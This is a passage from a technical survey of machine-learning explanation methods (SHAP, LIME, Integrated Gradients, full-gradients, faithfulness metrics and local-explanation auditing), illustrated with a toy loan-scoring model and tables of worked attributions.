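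The theorem then follows from comparing two models with the same attributions, one for which the null hypothesis is true and another for which the alternative is true. Any rule that uses only the attributions must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any short summary of a complicated model will be the same for some pair of different models. They add that the pair can always differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about. They also show that some kinds of attribution avoid this problem. If the question is whether a small enough change to a feature affects the output, the gradient always gives the right answer, because it does not depend on a baseline. The trade-off is that it violates completeness.

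Similar failures occur with yes/no features, where the theorem does not strictly apply. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which it classes only one feature as relevant, but that feature's SHAP value is 0. In one example, an irrelevant feature has a SHAP value of 1/2.

An artificial scoring rule with the same shares shows how this can happen. Everyone with a steady income scores 1, whatever their record. Without a steady income, applicants score 2 if their record is clean and −2 if it is not. The average score is 1/2 when the four types of applicant are equally common. For an applicant with both features, the calculation is:

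| Order | Steady income adds | Clean record adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/2 |
| Record first | 1 − 3/2 = −1/2 | 3/2 − 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The attributions add up to the correct total, but the record gets all the credit, even though changing it would leave this applicant's score at 1. Income alone guarantees that score but gets no credit.

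### Average cases and trained networks

One could reply that the theorem concerns the worst case. A bank does not choose its model from all possible functions, and training may never produce anything like the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that extra knowledge about the model could make these methods work, but point out that a cap on how steeply the output can change is not enough. They also offer two kinds of evidence about less contrived cases.

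The first is a calculation for the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, they find that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 3/4, the attribution is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time.

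This result is less general than it looks, because the proof assumes a baseline mean of 0, a condition missing from the stated result. With a mean of 0.9 and a mean square of 0.82, the attribution is 0.18a − 0.1, and the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

The experiments are more telling. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds on each of eight standard datasets and explained the outputs for 20 test examples. Five of the datasets were tables, covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images.

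They set two end-tasks, or questions that a user might want an explanation to answer. For recourse, the question was whether raising a feature would lead to a higher output than lowering it. The researchers found the true answer by moving the feature up to 10% of its range in each direction, then checked whether a high attribution predicted it. For spurious features, the question was whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, and they checked whether a large positive or negative attribution predicted this.

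SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The results for Integrated Gradients also depended on the baseline. Setting all features to zero generally worked worse than setting them to their minimum values. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it on altered inputs.

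The recourse results partly reflect how the researchers read the attributions. Suppose a model's score is twice an applicant's income, measured on a scale where the average is 0. An applicant with an income of −0.5 gets an attribution of −1, although a raise would help. Treating a positive attribution as a reason to raise the feature gives the wrong advice to everyone below average, even for a model this simple. A more careful user would divide the attribution by the income's distance from the average and get the correct slope, 2.

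The theorem shows that no such correction works for all models in a rich class, but the experiments did not try one, so they cannot show how often it would work in practice. They are better evidence against the common habit of using SHAP and Integrated Gradients to decide which features to adjust, since Bilodeau and colleagues took their reading from published work that does this. The image results provide little evidence about completeness in particular, because gradients failed there too.

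The networks were also small by current standards. The image networks were ordinary convolutional ones, the weakest of which reached 80% accuracy. Later studies have looked at other kinds of model, but the evidence is limited. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a judge saw the inputs and SHAP values of a forecasting model made of decision trees. The researchers changed the features with the largest SHAP values and asked the judge whether the output would be higher, lower or about the same. The judge was right in 53% of 120 attempts. The study compares this with a chance rate of 33%, but 28 of the 60 true answers were "higher", so always giving that answer would have scored 47%. With so few attempts, 53% is not clearly better, and the study had no condition without SHAP values.

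*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) examines lending, where companies often give refused applicants a list of the features that SHAP or LIME ranks highest. It found that these lists can include features that would not help the applicant if changed, and that applicants can receive them even when they have no way to reverse the refusal. It proposes ranking features by the probability that changing them would lead to approval. This supports the practical side of the objection, but completeness cannot be the only cause, because LIME has the same problem without satisfying completeness.

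### Stable attributions and correct totals

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, had already found that completeness conflicts with another property users might expect. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Since one formula produces every output in a region, it seems reasonable for all inputs there to have the same attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret call this property weak dependence, and the gradient has it.

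Completeness in its usual sense requires the attributions to add up to the output. The output normally changes from one input to the next within a region, so attributions that stay the same throughout the region cannot always do this. Srinivas and Fleuret used a looser definition, which requires only that a user can work out the output from the attributions and the input together, for example by multiplying each weight by the value of its feature.

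The proof is another counting argument. In a region with D features, the formula has D + 1 numbers (D weights and a constant), but an attribution has only D. Two different formulas must therefore share the same attributions, and nobody could recover both sets of outputs from them. This argument assumes that the attributions vary continuously with the weights and the constant, because some discontinuous functions can encode D + 1 real numbers in D.

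With a baseline, the looser version has exceptions. The conflict disappears if the network has no constants, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region, because the constants then cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret regard these as corner cases.

The paper illustrates the conflict with a model whose output is x1 + 3x2 when both features are at most 1, 3x1 + x2 when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0), and every input in the table is in the region where x1 has three times the weight of x2.

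| Input | Integrated Gradients for x1 | Integrated Gradients for x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The line from the baseline to the input first crosses the region where x2 has the larger weight. When the input is just beyond that region, most of the line lies inside it, so Integrated Gradients gives x2 the larger share. It is fair to say that x2 accounted for more of the increase in output from 0 to 6, but a user who wants to increase the output further from (1.5, 1.5) should change x1.

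Srinivas and Fleuret's solution, which they call full-gradients, is to give shares to the constants inside the network as well as to the features. It satisfies both properties and needs no baseline. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) with an input of 2, the feature gets 0 and the leading constant gets 1, which is the whole output. This explanation is accurate and could help an engineer, but an applicant can do little with it. When Srinivas and Fleuret combine the shares into a single map over the pixels, they acknowledge that the map can no longer satisfy both properties.

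### Height and slope

*InstaSHAP* argues that these criticisms test SHAP on the wrong question. A SHAP value measures height, meaning how far a feature lifts the output above the reference value. It does not measure slope, so tests that treat it as a gradient are ill-posed. On this view, the attribution of 1 in the income example is correct because the applicant's score is 1 above the average.

One of the paper's examples is f(x1, x2) = cos(2πx1) + sin(2πx2), with both features uniform between −1 and 1. The SHAP value for x1 is cos(2πx1), which is 0 when x1 = 1/4, although this is one of the points where the output changes fastest with x1. A SHAP value of 0 here means that the x1 term is at its average, so it is a mistake to conclude that x1 has no effect.

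Both sides therefore agree about what the number means but disagree about how much to blame the method's users for misreading it. The misreading is common enough to appear in research on clinical trials. Accepting the reply also means giving up a single SHAP value as a basis for advice about what to change, which is a large part of what people want from explanations of credit decisions.

*InstaSHAP* suggests answering questions about slope by tracing the SHAP values as one feature changes at a time. This works in the income example because the attribution is always the score plus 1, so its trace has the same shape as the model. The paper proves, for conditional SHAP, that such traces can answer every question about a class of models only if the class has no feature interactions, meaning that no feature's effect depends on the value of another.

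The three lenders show what goes wrong when features do interact. If the approved applicant loses the steady income, the income's own share falls from 1/2 to 0 with every lender. Judging by this trace, the score should also fall by 1/2 each time, but it does so only with the averaging lender. Adding up both features' shares for the changed applicant would give the correct scores of 0, 1 and 1/2. But completeness guarantees that this sum equals the model's output minus the baseline output, so the user could have got the same information by running the model once, without the explanation.

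The paper also suggests checking whether SHAP is suitable by training a generalised additive model, which is a sum of one-feature functions, on the same data. Users can generally trust SHAP on that dataset if the additive model matches the original model's accuracy, and should be wary otherwise. Additive models often do well on tabular data, but on a bird-identification task the gap in accuracy was large. The check is useful, but much of the objection remains, because SHAP is safest where a model simple enough to read would have been nearly as accurate.

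### Asking for the right total in every region

Haddad and colleagues object that completeness applies only to the whole input. They propose requiring it for many parts of an image at once. They black out some of the image, run the classifier on what is left, and compare its response with the sum of the attributions in the visible part. They call the difference the completeness gap.

Their example is a photograph of an owl. The classifier outputs 0.8 for the full image and for each of three versions with different areas blacked out. If the attributions have to total 0.8 in every version and none of them is negative, they must all lie in the central strip that stays visible throughout, which contains the owl. A flat map, which spreads the 0.8 evenly over the image, meets the requirement for the full image but not for the blacked-out versions.

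In practice the requirements often contradict one another, so the method keeps the gaps small instead of eliminating them. It generates 1,000 random masks and adjusts the attributions in 500 steps to reduce

(1 / 2M) Σ (1 / |m|) × (r(m) − a(m))²,

where M is the number of masks, |m| is the size of the visible part, r(m) is the classifier's response to it and a(m) is the sum of the attributions there. Two further terms favour smooth maps with few highlighted areas. LIME and SHAP make similar fits with different weights, and SHAP also insists on an exact total for the whole input.

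For the lenders, the parts are income alone, the record alone and both together. Using each part once and leaving out the two extra terms, the formula gives these results:

| Lender | Share for each feature | Total | Loss from removing one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Lenient | 3/4 | 3/2 | 0 |
| Averaging | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The shares now distinguish the lenders, but only the averaging lender's add up to 1. The shares also get smaller as the losses get larger, because they depend heavily on what a feature achieves alone. The applicant with the steady job could still wrongly assume that a feature with a small share is safe to lose.

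The supplement to *Soft Local Completeness* includes an image version of the lenient lender, a picture with two copies of the same bird, an indigo bunting. The classifier's response is above 0.99 for the whole picture and for either half, so no set of attributions can add up to the right total for all three. The method still highlights both birds.

Haddad and colleagues compared their method with 14 others, though not every method ran on every network. One test adds an image's pixels in order of importance, then removes them in the same order, and compares the classifier's average confidence in the two cases. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs classified by the network DenseNet201, the standard version of the new method scored 51.4, the best rival 46.7 and Integrated Gradients 32.9. With a small vision transformer, a newer kind of network, the new method scored 54.0 and the best rival 42.0.

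These tests somewhat favour the new method, because they measure how a classifier responds to partly blacked-out images, and the method fits its attributions to the same kind of response. A benchmark of artificial birds, which removes whole parts such as beaks and wings, is a more independent check. On this benchmark, the new method scored 0.78 against 0.73 for the best rival on one network, and 0.88 against 0.87 on another. These results are encouraging evidence for regional completeness as a guide to making explanations, but the method lacks the guarantees that made completeness attractive. It does not ensure an exact total and, according to the supplement, does not guarantee linearity or a share of zero for an input that the model ignores.

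## What it takes to be faithful to one decision

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change the input, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They have proposed many scores based on this idea, and the scores often give conflicting results.

### Predicting the change in the output

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score for feature attributions called infidelity. The evaluator changes the input by some amount I, uses the attributions φ to predict how far the output will fall, and compares the prediction with the actual fall:

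infidelity = E[ (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ].

Here φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the size of its change and adds up the results. E is the average over the changes the evaluator chooses to test, and a perfect score is 0. In the loan model with a baseline of (0, 0), removing a feature changes it by 1, so the predicted fall is the sum of the removed features' attributions.

Suppose we run three equally weighted tests on the approved applicant: removing the steady income, removing the clean record, and removing both. The strict lender's score falls by 1 in each test.

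| Attributions | Predicted fall without income | Predicted fall without record | Predicted fall without both | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (Shapley values) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 1 and 1 (removing one feature at a time) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 and 2/3 (LIME) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/9 |

LIME's coefficients score best of any pair of numbers on these three tests, but a different choice of tests would change which pair scores best. The pair 1 and 1 is perfect if the evaluator only removes one feature at a time. If the evaluator only removes both together, any pair that adds up to 1 is perfect, including 100 and −99.

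Yeh and colleagues prove that this last result is general. When the only test replaces the whole input with the baseline, an explanation has the lowest possible infidelity exactly when it satisfies completeness. Completeness is therefore a test of faithfulness, but one that makes only a single comparison. They also show that the gradient has the lowest infidelity when the tests make tiny changes to single features, and that Shapley values do when the removals are weighted as in SHAP. Several rival methods can therefore each be the most faithful one possible, depending on the tests used.

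### Deleting the reasons, or keeping only them

Some explanations name the features that mattered without giving them numbers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, call such a selection a rationale and score it in two ways. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer and R is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without R),

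sufficiency = m(x) − m(R alone).

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because deleting the words that drove the answer should make the model less confident, and low sufficiency, because those words should support the answer by themselves. To score a method that gives every word a number, DeYoung and colleagues take its highest-ranked words as the rationale and average the scores over several cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 50%.

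Suppose each of the three lenders explains the approval with the rationale "steady income".

| Lender | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Lenient | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Averaging | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |

For the strict lender, this rationale gets the best possible comprehensiveness score and the worst possible sufficiency score. For the lenient lender, the scores are reversed. Both scores are correct for both lenders. The strict lender's approval depended on the income, but the income alone would not have been enough. The lenient lender would have approved the applicant with or without it.

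On real text, LIME's scores do carry some information about which words matter to a classifier. In a dataset of film reviews, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered a classifier's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 for random words. Keeping only LIME's words lowered it by 0.093, compared with 0.330 for keeping only random ones. DeYoung and colleagues also tested attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that people sometimes read as importance scores. These were more plausible than LIME's scores, in that they agreed better with the passages human annotators had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280 on a standard measure of agreement), but they were less faithful by the deletion test, because removing the words they favoured lowered confidence by 0.129.

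All such tests use altered inputs that may be unlike anything in the training data, such as a review with its key words missing, so a drop in confidence may partly reflect the strangeness of the input. A common remedy is to retrain the model on altered inputs before testing it, but Li and colleagues found a problem with that too. They made two versions of a standard set of small photographs, altering 70% of every image in each. Both versions hid the object in the centre, but one also altered a small region at the edge, chosen according to what the picture showed. A model retrained on that version reached almost 90% accuracy by using the new clue, while a model retrained on the other stayed below 70%. An evaluator who took the high accuracy as a sign that the important pixels were still there would be wrong.

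### Three explanations with three winners

Shanklin and colleagues construct a model in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation of the same output best, which shows that the disagreement can arise without strange inputs or measurement error. The model has four yes/no features and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. In this example, they measure infidelity by removing one feature at a time, and the rationale consists of the two features with the largest attributions.

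| Explanation | Attributions | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A matches the four single losses exactly. But features 1 and 2 add almost nothing to the score without the others. A case with only those two features has a score of 1, so A has the worst sufficiency. C has the best comprehensiveness because deleting features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, which gives the same low score.

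Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict because features interact. If the model were a sum of one-feature functions, each feature would contribute a fixed amount. The drop in output from keeping only the rationale would then equal the contribution of the remaining features, so the two scores would always add up to the same total and rank rationales identically.

Shanklin and colleagues say that measures of faithfulness differ in the altered inputs compared with the original, the model responses that count in the explanation's favour, and the method of combining the results. They rewrite eight published measures in these terms, and four are enough to show the range.

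| Measure | What it compares with the original | What counts as agreement | How it combines results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs with chosen changes | Predicted fall close to the actual fall | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | Larger attributions go with larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A large fall | Single comparison |
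| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | A small fall | Single comparison |

Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged but can greatly increase the infidelity. Tests that delete features in order of importance do not measure the size of the attributions at all. Li and colleagues give the example of attributions of 1, 2 and 3 and attributions of 1, 1.1 and 100. Both sets produce the same order of deletion and so the same score, although one attribution in the second set is far larger than the others.

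Shanklin and colleagues think such disagreements arise because the explanations are ambiguous, whereas some researchers have concluded that the measures are too unreliable to use. "Steady income" may mean that the approval depended on the income or that the income was enough for approval, and someone has to decide which before the explanation can be checked. They propose choosing the meaning based on what the explanation is for, and they try this approach on US credit notices.

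In Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature example, every number is exact and the rankings still conflict, which supports their argument. With real models, it is harder to tell a different claim from a different way of measuring the same claim. An evaluator who replaces missing features with averages instead of zeros may be doing either, and Shanklin and colleagues leave that open. In either case, it means little to call an explanation faithful without saying which test it passed.

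### Moving the error around

Explanation methods differ in much the same way as the measures. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all approximate the original model with a linear one around a single input. They differ in which altered inputs they use to compare the two models (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the error. LIME and KernelSHAP use versions of the input with features switched off, SmoothGrad uses noisy copies, and Integrated Gradients uses points on the line from the baseline to the input.

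In the loan model, any linear formula's scores for (1, 1) and (0, 0) have the same sum as its scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The strict lender's scores add up to 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. A linear explanation of this lender therefore has errors that total at least 1 over the four applicants, and changing the method can shift these errors between applicants but cannot eliminate them.

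| Linear explanation | Error at (1, 1) | Error at (1, 0) | Error at (0, 1) | Error at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: −4/9 + (2/3)x1 + (2/3)x2 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| SHAP: (1/2)x1 + (1/2)x2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| One removal at a time: −1 + x1 + x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Because completeness makes SHAP exact at both ends, all of its error falls on the two applicants in between.

Han and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error of any simple model in the class G over all inputs. For the strict lender and linear explanations, it is 1/4, which the formula −1/4 + x1/2 + x2/2 achieves. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, the same input has another neighbourhood in which the explanation's worst error is at least d(f, G). This is because, by definition, the explanation's error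 is at least d(f, G) at the input where it does worst, and the line from the original input to that one can serve as the new neighbourhood.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees only that at least one bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may extend to an input that nobody cares about. It also guarantees nothing when the original model is itself in the simple class, because d(f, G) is then 0.

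Which explanation method performs best depends partly on the test. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, explained 100 of its predictions, and then altered the features that each method ranked least important. If the ranking is good, the output should barely change. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers set those features to zero, whereas plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when the researchers added noise. The results were similar for a credit dataset.

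### An explanation as a region and a rule

If a simple explanation of a complicated model has to be wrong somewhere, it would help to know where it is supposed to hold. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, build this into their definition. For a model that gives yes/no decisions, they define a local explanation as a region R that contains the input, together with a simple rule g for the cases in that region. Two numbers describe it:

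local loss = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) given that x′ is in R ],

local mass = Pr[ x′ is in R ],

where x′ is a random case from the data. The loss is the rule's error rate inside the region, and the mass is the share of all cases that the region covers.

The table gives some possible explanations for the approved applicant, assuming as before that half the strict lender's applicants have each feature and that the features are unrelated.

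| Region | Rule | Local loss | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with both features | Approve | 0 | 1/4 |
| Applicants with a steady income | Approve | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Applicants with a steady income | Approve if the record is clean | 0 | 1/2 |
| All applicants | Approve if the record is clean | 1/4 | 1 |

Anyone can get a perfect loss by shrinking the region to the input itself and repeating the model's decision as the rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call such explanations worthless because they provide no insight beyond the decision. In the loan model, even a single type of applicant makes up a quarter of the data, but if the model used a feature such as exact income, a region of one point would have a zero share of the data. At the other extreme, a rule that is accurate for everyone could replace the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg do not propose an ideal size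 for the region.

Some methods fit this definition well. Anchors (Ribeiro et al., 2018) finds ranges for several features within which the decision is nearly always the same. Gradients and LIME imply a linear rule near the input but don't specify the size of the region where it holds.

Shapley methods fall outside the framework because it is unclear which region or rule a set of Shapley values corresponds to. Han and colleagues treat KernelSHAP as a linear fit, but it is fitted to altered versions of one input rather than to real cases in a region. SHAP values can therefore account for an applicant's whole score without committing the lender to any claim about other applicants that local loss could test.

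Accuracy and coverage can conflict even with two features. For the lender who approves people with both features or neither, no linear rule can match the decisions for all four types of applicant. A linear rule can be right about any three types, so it must either be wrong about a quarter of all applicants or leave a quarter out. With more features, the trade-off can become much worse.

### Three spheres

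Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg demonstrate this with data that lie on three spheres around a common centre, in a space with d features. The middle sphere has a radius of 1, the inner one is slightly smaller and the outer one slightly larger, and each holds a third of the cases. The model answers "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. Take any case on the outer sphere, any ball-shaped region that contains it and any linear rule. Then

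local loss ≥ 1/6 or local mass ≤ 3^(1−d).

With 10 features, a linear explanation that is wrong on less than a sixth of its region can cover at most 1 case in 19,683. With 100 features, it can cover less than 1 case in 10^47.

This is because a linear rule has a flat boundary, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, while the spheres are curved. We can pair each point on the middle sphere with the point directly above it on the outer sphere. The rule classifies both points correctly only if its boundary passes through the narrow gap between them. Unless the region is very small, a flat boundary can do this for at most a third of the pairs. In each remaining pair, both points fall on the same side and one is misclassified, so the error rate on those two spheres is at least 1/3. The same argument applies to the inner sphere. Two neighbouring spheres hold at least half the cases in the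 region, so the overall error rate is at least 1/6. It can be lower only within a patch so small that the spheres look flat, and the share of a sphere in a small patch shrinks exponentially as d grows.

One step of the published proof uses an inequality in the wrong direction. It assumes that a cap extending 60 degrees from its centre covers at most 3^(1−d) of a sphere, but with 10 features such a cap covers about 6%. The result still holds because the gaps are narrow enough for the same argument to work with much smaller caps.

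The narrow gaps are also the best reason not to read too much into the example, because real data do not look like this. With 10 features, the outer radius exceeds the middle one by about 3 parts in a million, and the inner radius falls short of it by about 3 parts in 100 billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suspect that explanations of image classifiers are just as local, since a map of important pixels applies to one picture and hardly any other, but they did not measure this. They accept that Anchors can give useful explanations that outsiders can check for tabular data with few features.

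The trade-off was milder in measurements on more ordinary data. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that the error of linear explanations generally fell as the neighbourhood shrank. The exception was COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, where the model had so little local structure that shrinking the neighbourhood did not reduce the error.

A person can understand the spheres model completely from one sentence about distance from the centre, but an accurate linear explanation of any one of its decisions would cover almost none of its inputs. This is true whatever the size of the gaps.

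### Checking explanations from outside

The share of cases in a region also determines how easily outsiders can check an explanation. Imagine a consumer group that collects a lender's decisions and the explanations that came with them, but cannot run the model. To test one explanation, the group has to find other applicants in the explanation's region and count how often the rule gets their decisions wrong. If the region covers a share λ of applicants, a collection of n cases will contain about nλ from that region. Finding 50 takes about 5,000 cases when λ is 1%, and almost a million when λ is 1 in 19,683.

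A cleverer auditor might hope to pool weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this does not help in general. Their auditor wants to estimate what fraction of the explanations have a local loss of at least γ. They chose this quantity over the average loss because an average could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. Let ε₁ be the relative error the auditor will tolerate in the threshold γ, ε₂ the error in the estimated fraction, and ε the larger of the two. For every auditing strategy there are a model and a set of explanations for which

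n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases leave at least a one in three chance of an inaccurate estimate, where c₀ and c₁ are constants and λ is now the smallest share that any region covers. The proof uses models whose decisions within a region reveal nothing useful until the auditor has seen enough cases there, a number that grows as 1/ε.

They also give a strategy that works, which is to split the cases in two and test the explanations from one part on the decisions in the other. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs about

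1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases. When the tolerances are small, both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ, so the size of the regions is what mainly limits an outside audit. The explanations in the lower bound are as simple as those of Anchors, with one answer for a box-shaped region. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) gives further support to the negative result for explanations of that kind.

These worst-case results can be far too pessimistic. For one census dataset, the guarantee in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* required about 10^11 samples to compute an explanation, but 1,000 were enough in practice. A few unusual applicants can also make λ tiny even if most regions are large, because λ is the smallest share of any region. But the basic obstacle remains without worst-case assumptions, because an auditor who has seen no other case in a region has nothing to compare the rule with.

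An auditor who can run the model can create test cases inside a region instead of waiting for them to turn up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think the only solution is some form of greater access. They add that passing such an audit is necessary for trust but not sufficient, because a rule can match the model and still mislead. For example, the strict lender could tell an applicant with neither a clean record nor a steady income that it refuses everyone with a blemished record. That rule has a local loss of 0 and covers half of all applicants, but it doesn't mention that the lender would refuse this applicant for unsteady income even if their record were clean.

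## The case that many local explanations give a global picture

An explanation that holds for only a few cases may still be useful when combined with many others. A lender that explains every decision soon has thousands of explanations, covering the kinds of people who apply. Together they might show how the model behaves overall.

The strict lender, who requires both features, shows how this could work. Repeating LIME's calculation for each type of applicant gives these coefficients:

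| Applicant | Coefficient for income | Coefficient for record |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Steady income only | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Clean record only | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Income has a coefficient of 2/3 for people with a clean record and 1/3 for people with a blemished one. Each feature therefore counts for more when the other is present, which a reader couldn't learn from any single row. For the lenient lender, who approves anyone with at least one feature, each feature counts for less when the other is present.

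### Choosing which cases to read

Nobody can read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to choose a few. Their method, SP-LIME (for "submodular pick"), runs LIME on every case in a dataset and puts the sizes of the coefficients in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. For text, the importance of feature j is

Ij = √(Σi Wij),

so words that help to explain many cases score highly. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all the features that have a non-zero coefficient in at least one of them. SP-LIME looks for the set with the highest coverage, given how many explanations the user is willing to read.

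Finding the best set would take too long on a large dataset. But a case adds less coverage when the set already includes similar ones. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that repeatedly adding the case that adds the most coverage will reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method by asking people recruited online to choose between the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and a version trained on cleaned data. The cleaned version scored lower on test posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the new web pages, at 69.0%, so ordinary test accuracy favoured the worse classifier. Each participant saw explanations of only six documents, with six words highlighted in each. Most chose the better classifier, and they did so more often when SP-LIME picked the documents than when the documents were picked at random.

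In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

These results are good evidence that a handful of explanations can expose a fault that affects many decisions. Predicting a model's outputs on new inputs is harder, and SP-LIME does not select cases for that purpose. Its coverage score increases when an explanation adds a new feature, but not when it shows the model using the same features differently. All four of the strict lender's explanations involve both features, so any one of them gives full coverage and the other three add nothing to the score, even though a reader has to compare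 them to see the interaction.

### Plotting every explanation

Another option is to plot all the explanations together. *Explainable AI for Trees*, by SHAP co-author Scott Lundberg and his colleagues, made this practical for models built from decision trees. It introduced an algorithm that calculates exact SHAP values for these models in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

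One example is a model that predicted deaths among 14,407 participants in a US health survey from 79 features. In its summary plots, each dot is a person, and the dot's position gives the SHAP value of one feature, which is how much that feature raised or lowered the person's predicted risk. For many medical tests, the dots had a long tail only on the side of higher risk. Abnormal results could greatly raise a few people's predicted risk, but no result lowered anyone's by as much. A bar chart of average effect sizes would hide these rare effects.

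Dependence plots show a feature's SHAP value against the feature's value. For systolic blood pressure, the plot reproduced the known point where risk begins to rise. It also showed that a reading of 180 mmHg raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. Such an interaction appears as a vertical spread among people with the same reading.

The most practical result came from a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. The researchers divided up the model's error instead of its output. When they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data, the overall error did not visibly change, but the swap showed up clearly in the plot for one of the rooms. The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had noticed: a temporary fault in the electronic records and a gradual change in the duration of one heart procedure.

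The lender example shows why plotting individual values can work. The next table gives the SHAP value of income for each type of applicant, measured relative to the average applicant. As before, half the applicants have each feature and the features are unrelated.

| Lender | Both features | Income only | Record only | Neither | Average | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3/8 | 1/8 | −3/8 | −1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
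| Lenient | 1/8 | 3/8 | −1/8 | −3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Averaging | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both or neither | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The four middle columns differ from lender to lender, but the strict and lenient lenders look identical in a plain dependence plot. Both have dots at 3/8 and 1/8 for people with a steady income and at −1/8 and −3/8 for people without one. Colouring the dots by repayment record distinguishes the two lenders. This is easy with two features, but with dozens, a user has to work out which one to colour by, and an interaction among three or more may not be visible in any such plot.

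### Models that local explanations recover exactly

For one kind of model, SHAP values do provide a complete global picture. Suppose the model is additive:

f(x) = g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gd(xd).

When feature j joins a group, interventional SHAP changes that feature's term from its average, E[gj], to its actual value, gj(xj), and leaves the other terms alone. Feature j makes this same contribution to every group, so averaging over orders of arrival has no effect:

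φj = gj(xj) − E[gj].

A dependence plot for feature j therefore traces the curve gj exactly, apart from a constant shift. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that this holds however strongly the features depend on one another. They also trained an additive model on US census data and found that SHAP values from the standard software lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

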